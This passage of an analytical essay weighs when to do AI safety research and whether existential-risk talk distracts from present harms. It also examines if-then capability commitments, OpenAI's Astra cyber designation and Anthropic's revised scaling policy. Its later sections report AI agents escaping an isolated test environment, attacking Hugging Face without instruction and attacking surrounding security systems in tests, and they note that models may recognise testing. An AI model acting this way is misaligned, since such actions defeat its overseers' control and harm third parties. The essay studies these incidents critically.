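|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

At 1 in 200, she should work on growth, and even waiting is nine times as good as research now. Hanson was right that this chance is high enough to justify doing something, but on Ord's figures it should not be specific research. Research now becomes better than waiting at a yearly chance of about 11%. At 1 in 5, it is far better than waiting but still slightly worse than growth, because *q* is 0.988 before rounding, just short of 0.99.

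The two rows shouldn't both use a tenth, though. Ord suggested that figure when he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the chance is 1 in 5 every year, the average wait is only five years, and she can learn much more from existing systems about the ones that will matter. If research now is worth half as much as later research, it beats waiting when *q* exceeds 0.5 and beats growth when *q* exceeds 0.95, so at 1 in 5 it is clearly the best choice.

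Ord's 2026 forecast falls between the two rows. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives a 10% chance that it is more than a hundred years away, so *q* over twenty years is between 0.5 and 0.9. She should wait if research now is worth a tenth as much as later research, but do it now if it is worth half as much. Her decision therefore depends as much on how well present research will carry over to future systems as on when transformative AI arrives. She can get some evidence about how well it will carry over by checking which older research still applies to current systems.

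The example leaves out benefits to current users, which research on reward hacking would bring even if *q* were zero. It also covers only one extra year of work, not the whole field. If everybody chose growth, there would be nobody to teach the students, and the first few people to do specific research would be unusually valuable.

### The advice in hindsight

In 2026 a curator on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, drew readers' attention back to Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project. The curator asked whether the community had allocated its resources correctly in the decade after the essay appeared, or should have put more into funding, influence, general expertise and its own growth.

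One reader was reluctant to question a marked success, but thought that the community still lacked the talent and power it needed for its problems, and that it had repeatedly taken people and money away from projects that were growing well. Another wished it had invested in growth like the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose more meaningful careers. Both would have followed Ord's advice more closely. But both belong to the movement they think should have been bigger, and nobody can observe what the same people would have achieved by recruiting more and researching less.

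The research record only partly supports Ord. MIRI's mathematics suffered from nearsightedness, since its researchers prepared for idealised machines and companies built something else. But learning from human choices and the study of wrongly learned goals both began as specific research in the decade that Ord had wanted to devote more to growth, and both were useful before it ended. Judging the decade by these successes, however, overlooks that researchers in 2014 didn't know which projects would succeed. Cotton-Barratt noticed a similar problem with dates. If an event has a 1% chance of coming soon and doesn't come, people looking back tend to think the chance was always close to zero, which discourages anyone from spending twenty years on it.

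Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, when many of his readers thought that AI was too close for slow projects. He argued that nobody should plan around a single date, because experts disagree too much and even those known for early forecasts are very unsure. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI ran from three years to 100.

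He also drew on an essay by Helen Toner to describe how the terms of the debate had changed. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years and thought this was soon enough to start preparing, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30. Many people who now defend long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, a forecast that used to be the argument for starting to prepare.

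Ord rejects waiting until the date becomes clear, because he thinks it will stay uncertain until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be possible. This is his main disagreement with Hanson, whose tracking system would be useful only if it gave several years' notice. The sudden revision of the AI Futures forecasts in November 2026 suggests that it might not give that much notice.

Uncertainty also doesn't justify assuming whichever date one prefers. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor whose town is beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts agree that it might not. He wants governments and academics to do much more to prepare for AI that comes early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too much on that possibility and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as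 founding a research field, completing a doctorate or writing a book.

Some of these projects will have to work in a world that nobody can yet describe. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be leading, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore advises people planning for later dates to rely less on the details of today's technology and politics. Nearsightedness is still a problem, as it was in 2014, but he thinks slow projects can be valuable enough to make up for it. For example, when he first met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord is describing a success he watched, and people who spent the same years on fields that came to nothing would give a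 less encouraging account.

Ord gives the example of a book, which he reckons needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, write, publish and read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. The book is still the better choice for a writer whose next best project is worth half as much. Ord adds that direct work on AI safety has an extra advantage now because few people do it yet, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for these factors.

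Kokotajlo's median forecast is 2030, which makes the deduction much larger. A book begun in March 2026 would have less than an even chance of taking effect in time, so it would need to be about twice as valuable as a project she could finish in a few months.

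## Does speculation draw effort away from present problems?

A researcher who spends a year on a book about future AI can't spend that year on other work. Critics of singularity talk say that it also hurts other people by drawing attention away from harms that AI systems already cause, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

Speculation about a singularity could divert public concern, political attention, or practitioners' time and money. A person can worry about both biased hiring software and superintelligence. A legislature has limited time for hearings and debates, though one bill can cover several problems. A researcher's time is the most limited, since an hour spent on one experiment can't go to another. Evidence that the public isn't distracted is therefore little help in judging whether legislators or researchers are.

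### What the critics claim

Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, wrote that fears about AI's future were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". They had helped organise four workshops for a White House report and found no agreed way to assess how AI affects people over time in places such as hospitals and courtrooms.

One of Crawford and Calo's examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so its records rarely listed them as having needed further care, and the program learned to classify them as low-risk. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for "social-systems analysis", which would examine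 the hospital's guidelines and insurance policies as well as the program.

They thought that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate, but they didn't count the researchers who had been diverted. They also said that even the many researchers who rejected the idea of a singularity supported putting relatively untested systems into social institutions. This weakens their case, since people who never took the singularity seriously can't have neglected present harms because of it. Enthusiasm for the technology would explain the neglect equally well.

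The complaint became much more common in 2023, after the heads of several AI companies signed the statement on extinction. In June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that "doomsday talk" encourages countries to race for powerful AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens arguments for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

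Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a similar argument that summer in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They wrote that company laboratories publish reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also denied that language models have any ability to reason. That claim looks much weaker after three more years of progress, but the harms they listed are just as serious if the models can reason.

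Andrew Ng complained in 2023 that the ratio of attention on hypothetical future harms to actual ones seemed "out of whack". He accepted that every field should examine both, but asked whether any other engineering discipline gave hypothetical problems so much attention. That December he wrote in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that congressional and White House leaders had "limited bandwidth" for AI, and that worries about catastrophe might distract them from risky products.

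These critics disagree about how speculation affects regulation. The *Nature* editorial warned that it weakens the case for regulating AI companies. Ng warned that large companies use it to get licensing rules that smaller competitors and open-source developers can't meet. Both could be right if the companies want strict rules on building large models and loose rules on how people use them. But in that case, a new law on large models would support Ng's account and count against part of *Nature*'s, so the charge of "distraction" needs to be split into separate claims that can be checked.

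### What alarming headlines do to public concern

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

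The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about catastrophic risks from AI, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

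In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They realised that this "capability" question might mix up an outcome's probability with its seriousness. In Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and what its impact would be if it occurred. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

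As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of *immediate* harms. The next table shows the results for those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
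| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (*P* below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (*P* = 0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (*P* = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (*P* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*P* = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (*P* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*P* = 0.67) |

A *P* value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The values in the table include a correction because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses. Without it, testing each hypothesis at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce three or four false positives on average if all 69 effects were zero.

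Six of the seven effects are positive, so the headlines tended, if anything, to increase concern about immediate harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Its corrected *P* value of 0.051 only just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and its uncorrected value rounded to zero. Dismissing the fall for missing the threshold would put too much weight on a convention.

Study 3, which had more participants and found a small rise, is a better reason to doubt it. A rough calculation from Study 3's published figures gives a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely for that sample. The studies differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas people in Study 3 rated every statement.

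Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that existential narratives do not reduce the public's considerable worry about immediate harms. This seems right for people who have just read a few headlines.

Critics of the companies can still point to several things the experiments didn't test. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, so the effect of reading such stories for years is unknown. They were also members of the public, not legislators deciding what to debate or practitioners deciding what to study. The ratings didn't require them to choose between risks, since they could give every risk nine out of ten. Studies 1 and 2 included some rankings, but the researchers based their verdict on the ratings.

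The comparison with the control group shows how reading about catastrophe affects people compared with reading nothing. It leaves out another kind of distraction, in which a newspaper story about extinction may take the place of one about wrongful arrests. Readers can't become concerned about arrests they never hear of. To test this, researchers would have to study what editors publish as well as how readers respond.

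*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as people, makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says they leave open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

### Companies and legislatures

Claims about institutions are harder to test, because nobody can assign governments at random to hear about superintelligence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, made the claims easier to examine by setting them out as a formal argument:

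1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Politicians focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. The talk therefore distracts from those harms.

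For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. They found the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so he has an interest in the answer. Readers can check their reasons, however, and some are better than others.

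Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also increasing. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both, since it attracted investors and alarmed people. Their explanation is a good reason not to infer from the timing that one caused the other. But speculation may have encouraged investment earlier, because people who were worried about advanced AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic. If they had ignored the subject, one or both companies might not exist. This supports the claim that speculation led to investment, but not that the investment came at the expense of work on present harms.

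The reply about executives is that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement, and that executives could already dominate such discussions. Tobacco and energy companies had great influence over policy while playing down the dangers of their products, so executives probably don't need talk of extinction to be heard. A list of signatures is poor evidence about influence, though, because it doesn't show who gets to meet the president. Hanna and Bender had pointed to such a meeting in 2023, after which companies made voluntary commitments instead of accepting binding rules.

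Both sides rely on anecdotes about how companies frame the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues recall that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini system "unacceptable" and that the company took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers' allegations that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which a company trying to publicise those risks would have little reason to do. On the other side, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that alarming announcements were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". A systematic count of what companies tell legislators would be more convincing than these examples.

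There is more evidence about politicians, who certainly heard about extreme risks. At a U.S. Senate hearing in July 2023, the senator who opened the session spoke of the "science fiction image" of an intelligent device out of control, and told the three witnesses that their testimony reinforced such fears. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November also emphasised existential risk.

Policymakers still addressed present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other faked content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues treat the veto as evidence against the claim of distraction. It shows that the bill didn't take priority over the others in the end, but Ng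 was worried about time, and legislators had already spent time on the bill.

Events since then also suggest that a legislature can address both future risks and present problems. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and within weeks he signed another on companion chatbots. Internationally, attention to extreme risks fell for a time. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that policymakers moved away from them at the 2025 Paris summit, after two years of focusing on safety.

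The remaining premise is that the four effects would amount to distraction. Swoboda and colleagues answer that attention is not always a fixed quantity. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald that found that online interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it were still being funded. But growth doesn't rule out distraction. Suppose, with invented figures, that funding for work on present harms rose from $10 million to $15 million. If it would have risen to $20 million without the talk of extinction, the talk cost it $5 million. A researcher could estimate such a loss only by finding comparable places or periods with less of this talk.

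Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about today's systems might give priority to removing biased and abusive material from training data, which would do little to reduce the risk from a superintelligence. Such trade-offs are most likely when one institution funds everything from a single budget. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) describes a letter about such a case. Civil-society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wanted the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the US standards agency, to make sure that emerging concerns did not overshadow well-known harms. The groups were trying to prevent a diversion of effort, so their letter isn't evidence that one had happened.

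### Researchers, papers and money

Counts of practitioners are rough and use different definitions. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, Stephen McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated that they had about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research, up from 400 in all in 2022. AI Impacts found almost 20,000 people to invite to its latest survey of authors at leading AI conferences. The technical safety researchers would equal about 3% of that number, although the two groups only partly overlap.

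Publication counts give a similar impression. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University classed some 30,000 AI papers published from 2017 to 2022, about 2% of the total, as safety research. A few hundred specialists could not have written nearly that many, so most of the papers must have been about ordinary reliability and similar subjects rather than superintelligence.

People who study present harms are harder to count because they don't belong to one field. Crawford and Calo wanted contributions from disciplines including philosophy, law, sociology and anthropology, and a sociologist who studies policing software may never call herself an AI researcher.

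Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research in early 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million on them. That October, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years, or an average of $100 million a year, on making AI serve people in areas such as work, education and democracy. These are two programmes, not totals for their fields, and companies don't publish comparable figures for their own safety work. But the $40 million is about 0.16% of the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2023, and ten times as much would still be under 2%.

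Long-term safety is therefore too small a field to have drawn much effort from AI as a whole, but it could have drawn a good deal from work on present harms, which is also small. If 1,000 people worked on present harms (another invented figure) and a tenth of McAleese's 1,100 would otherwise have joined them, that work would be missing 110 people, about a tenth of its potential staff.

What the money would otherwise have bought depends on who is spending it:

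- *Philanthropists.* Open Philanthropy took up AI largely because of extreme risks. If it had decided that these were fanciful, it would probably have spent more on its other causes, such as pandemics and global health, and not on auditing hospital software.
- *AI companies.* A company that employed fewer safety researchers would probably employ more people to improve its models.
- *Governments and universities.* An agency or department responsible for both kinds of risk might well have spent the money on present harms.

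If these guesses about motives are right, public budgets and university posts are better places to look first for distraction than private grants. An economist could compare how agencies' grants changed after they took up extreme risks with how grants changed over the same period at similar agencies that never did.

Some work also addresses both present problems and speculative ones. The pneumonia program had learned an accidental feature of its records, much as the game-playing agents had learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin usually was. A method for seeing what a system has learned would help with both faults. For practitioners who study existing models, this is probably the best answer to the charge that speculation is a distraction, but it doesn't apply to someone whose work concerns only machines that nobody has built.

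Speculation may also discourage students from working on AI. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch, Ng reported that some high-school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction and didn't want to be part of that. Students who avoid AI won't work on its present harms either. Ng relied on comments from students taking courses designed by a company in which his fund had invested, and he gave no numbers. Speculation has also attracted people to AI research, and nobody has measured whether it attracts more people than it deters.

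The two camps may also be losing time to arguing with each other. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes their dispute as an "identity-based conflict" between people concerned about AI's existing effects and people concerned about its future ones. A researcher who thinks of the subject in terms of which group she belongs to may overlook a project that would help with both kinds of effects.

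### How much attention is too much?

Even if speculation has diverted effort from present problems, that effort may not have been wasted, because moving people to work on a distant danger is an improvement if the danger is large enough. Critics of the diversion therefore also need a view about the danger, and most of them have one.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan accepted that recent progress might have made a rogue AI more likely. But they argued that other risks were as important and much more urgent, because people would misuse AI to cause any given harm long before an AI caused it on its own. Events have not followed that order neatly. Criminals do misuse AI, but OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

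The philosopher Huw Price replied directly to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he is not neutral either. He suggested commercial aviation as a crude guide to the level of risk that people might accept. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the chance of a serious accident is roughly one in 10 million per flight.

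In his Senate statement, Ng gave less than a 0.1% chance that one of the world's top AI systems would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, less than 1% that other leading systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1% that the system would gain the means to do it. Multiplying these gives one in 10 million over a century. He offered this figure to illustrate the method.

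Ng's figure happens to equal Price's limit, although one is per century and the other per flight. So the two men disagree mainly about the probability, not about whether a tiny risk of extinction can matter. The median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%, half a million times Ng's figure.

The weakest step in Ng's calculation is the second, which assumes that other AI systems would almost always stop a harmful one. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than half of those in the test joined in. Systems from rival companies might behave differently, but similar training could also give them similar faults. If the chance that the other systems fail to stop it were 50% instead of 1%, Ng's total would rise fiftyfold, to one in 200,000.

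Price's principle is a good reply to any call to stop discussing extinction altogether, which the *Nature* headline seemed to be. It is less useful against Ng's complaint about the ratio, because a risk can be far too large to ignore and still deserve less money than fixing a hospital program that is endangering patients now. Price recognises that time and money are finite and recommends planning for both kinds of risk together, but he offers no way to decide how much each should get.

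In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects that believers have skipped the question of whether superintelligence is coming at all. He compares them to someone who lectures a bioethics conference on fences for cloned tyrannosaurs. He writes that before ChatGPT they asked what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived, and afterwards what would happen *when* it did. Nordmann had criticised the same shift from "if" to "when" in debates about nanotechnology. A safety researcher replied under Newport's post that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a tyrannosaur, and some of the field's founders thought it might kill everyone, people *should* be giving talks about fences.

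The reply is persuasive about whether to discuss the subject, and Newport's case has weakened since he wrote. He relied partly on the claim that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. Brookings also advised researchers with limited resources to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. By late 2026, however, METR was estimating how much AI had sped up a leading company's research. People who accepted the advice for that reason should now reconsider it, but those who prioritize present harms because those harms are certain don't need to.

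### What false alarms cost

Speculation could also damage the believers' own cause if false alarms led people to ignore a real one, as Robin Hanson feared. This can happen even when the warnings are sensible. Suppose a minister can't tell whether a group of forecasters is careful or careless. Danger follows one in five warnings from careful forecasters and one in a hundred from careless ones. She thinks the group is equally likely to be either, so at the first warning she puts the chance of danger at about 10%. The first five warnings pass without incident. That would happen about 33% of the time with careful forecasters and about 95% with careless ones, so she now thinks there is only a 26% chance that these forecasters are careful. When they warn her a sixth time, she puts the chance of danger at about 6%. Her reasoning is correct, but if the forecasters are careful, the true chance is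 still 20%.

The debate about AI shows signs of this effect. The Brookings commentary notes that the concern is not new, citing Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning. It concludes that there is "still plenty of time" and repeats Ng's remark about Mars. The shift away from discussing existential risk at the Paris summit also fits Hanson's account. But governments had other reasons to change the subject, such as wanting AI investment, so the summit is weak evidence that earlier warnings had used up their credibility.

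If they had, it soon recovered. In June 2025, a few months after the summit, members of a US House committee discussed the dangers of AGI with an awareness that Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said would have been unthinkable months before. The press also widely reported the warnings from company researchers in 2026. Politicians seem to have responded more to what AI could do than to how often people had warned them, much as Selman's colleagues changed their minds when neural networks began to recognise images.

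Waiting for strong evidence doesn't guarantee that people will listen either. Price recalls the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly had told his managers in a memo that the seals in the booster rockets might fail and kill the crew. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to go ahead. They had helped design the rockets and had identified which part might fail, why and when. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA, and all seven crew members died.

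## How does speculation enter engineering and evaluation work?

The *Challenger* engineers had to argue for a delay on the night before the launch, when it was hardest for their managers to agree. Several AI companies have tried to settle such arguments years ahead with if-then commitments, promises to take a specific precaution if an AI system has a specific capability. Someone then has to build an evaluation, a structured test for that capability. Building these evaluations is the most direct way that speculation about future AI becomes part of a practitioner's job.

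### From an imagined danger to a test

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 and explained it the following year in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example has four steps:

1. *Describe the threat.* Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those want to. An AI model that could replace an expert adviser would offer that knowledge to everyone who could use the model.
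2. *Set a threshold.* Karnofsky calls this a tripwire. The model reaches it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests imagining someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise, and a chance above 10%.
3. *Design an evaluation.* Testers need to find out whether a given model is close to the threshold.
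4. *State the precaution.* The company may offer such a model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A company that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

The evaluation is the hard part because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a model and a laboratory and see whether they could make the weapon. Researchers could instead give novices similar tasks with a harmless substitute. They could also have a human expert stand in for a future model and advise novices by chat, which would show where expert advice helps most before such a model exists. The easiest option is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

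Simple tests are informative mainly when the model fails them. A model that answers basic questions badly would probably make a poor adviser, but a model that answers them well might still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. Companies can allow for this by taking the precaution when a model nears the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. Tests can also mislead if testers prompt a model badly, which hides what it can do, or if the model has memorised the answers.

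People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can sign the same commitment. Someone who expects it next year thinks the commitment will soon trigger important precautions, while someone who expects it in fifty years thinks the commitment will require little more than running the tests until then. The commitment also avoids Nordmann's foreshortened conditional, because it treats the capability as hypothetical until a test detects it.

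Karnofsky says the method suits a few sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many minor incidents, so it would do little about biased hiring software. It also depends on somebody imagining the right danger, though he points out that precautions such as protecting model weights would help against many dangers, including some nobody has thought of. In a follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve advance preparation.

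### What novices managed in a laboratory

Karnofsky assumes in his example that a model's advice could make up for a novice's lack of experience. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial much like the harmless-substitute experiment. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models, while the control group had only the internet.

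Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). By this measure the models did not help, which is reassuring to anyone who had assumed that a model with high scores on written biology tests could enable a beginner to do a virologist's work.

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough calculation suggests that if AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less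 successful to more than twice as successful.

The trial is still much better evidence than a list of exam scores. It weakened the claim that models of mid-2025 gave novices dramatic help, but it can't show whether the models of late 2026 do. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work, and companies had released stronger models by then. Testers can run written questions on every new model, but a trial with people takes months, so a company that waited for one before every release would learn more and release its models much later.

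### A number for the intelligence explosion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes commitments of this type for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI sets them only for dangers that meet five conditions, which include that somebody can describe how the harm would happen and build a test that tracks it. The harm must also be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

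The Critical threshold for self-improvement describes something close to the start of Good's intelligence explosion. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is moving from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks.

An engineer can check OpenAI's measure of speed against a calendar, whereas Good's argument offered nothing similar to check. But the check is slow. If each generation of AI takes four weeks, three more will have appeared by the time there are three months of evidence. OpenAI acknowledges this delay by calling the measure a lagging indicator. The superhuman scientist criterion is meant to give earlier warning but is harder to define. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which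 would be well short of a fivefold speed-up, though the estimate concerns a different company and a different baseline.

### The Critical cyber level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks has been tested in practice. A model reaches it if, without human guidance, it can find and exploit flaws of every severity that the software's makers don't know about, in many well-protected and important real-world systems. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, again without human guidance, when given only a general goal. When OpenAI published this definition in April 2025, it had no model with such abilities. It promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached the threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards.

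The model that reached it was GPT-6 Astra, sixteen months later:

- *7 August 2026.* OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.
- *18 August.* In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run of this kind.
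- *28 August.* It restarted the large run under new safety requirements.
- *1 September.* In *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that became known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

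The definition refers to "many" systems, but the public evidence concerns a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI must have used judgement as well as scores, which its framework allows. The threshold was still specific enough to guide the tests, although OpenAI wrote it before it had any model that could reach it.

The promised precaution was less specific. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. This kept its promise only if those controls amounted to the Critical standard, which it had promised to specify first, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August.

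It is hard to say how much difference the commitment made, because the attack on Hugging Face only weeks earlier would probably have led OpenAI to tighten security even without a framework. The two-week pause followed that attack. But the threshold directly led OpenAI to extend its monitoring after 7 August from only training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

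In the framework, OpenAI had also warned of a danger much like the Hugging Face attack. It wrote in 2025 that models able to get around its isolation and monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. Fifteen months later, its agents got out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had speculated about the right danger but had not applied the precaution everywhere it was needed.

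Engineers then based a new test on the accident. They gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, and a more capable model may be better at recognising that it is being tested.

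### When a company withdraws its promise

Nobody outside OpenAI could have forced it to follow its framework, and companies can also rewrite such rules. Anthropic's original 2023 policy set levels of dangerous capability and required stronger safeguards at each. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company had committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the pledge. The new version relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, and outside reviewers.

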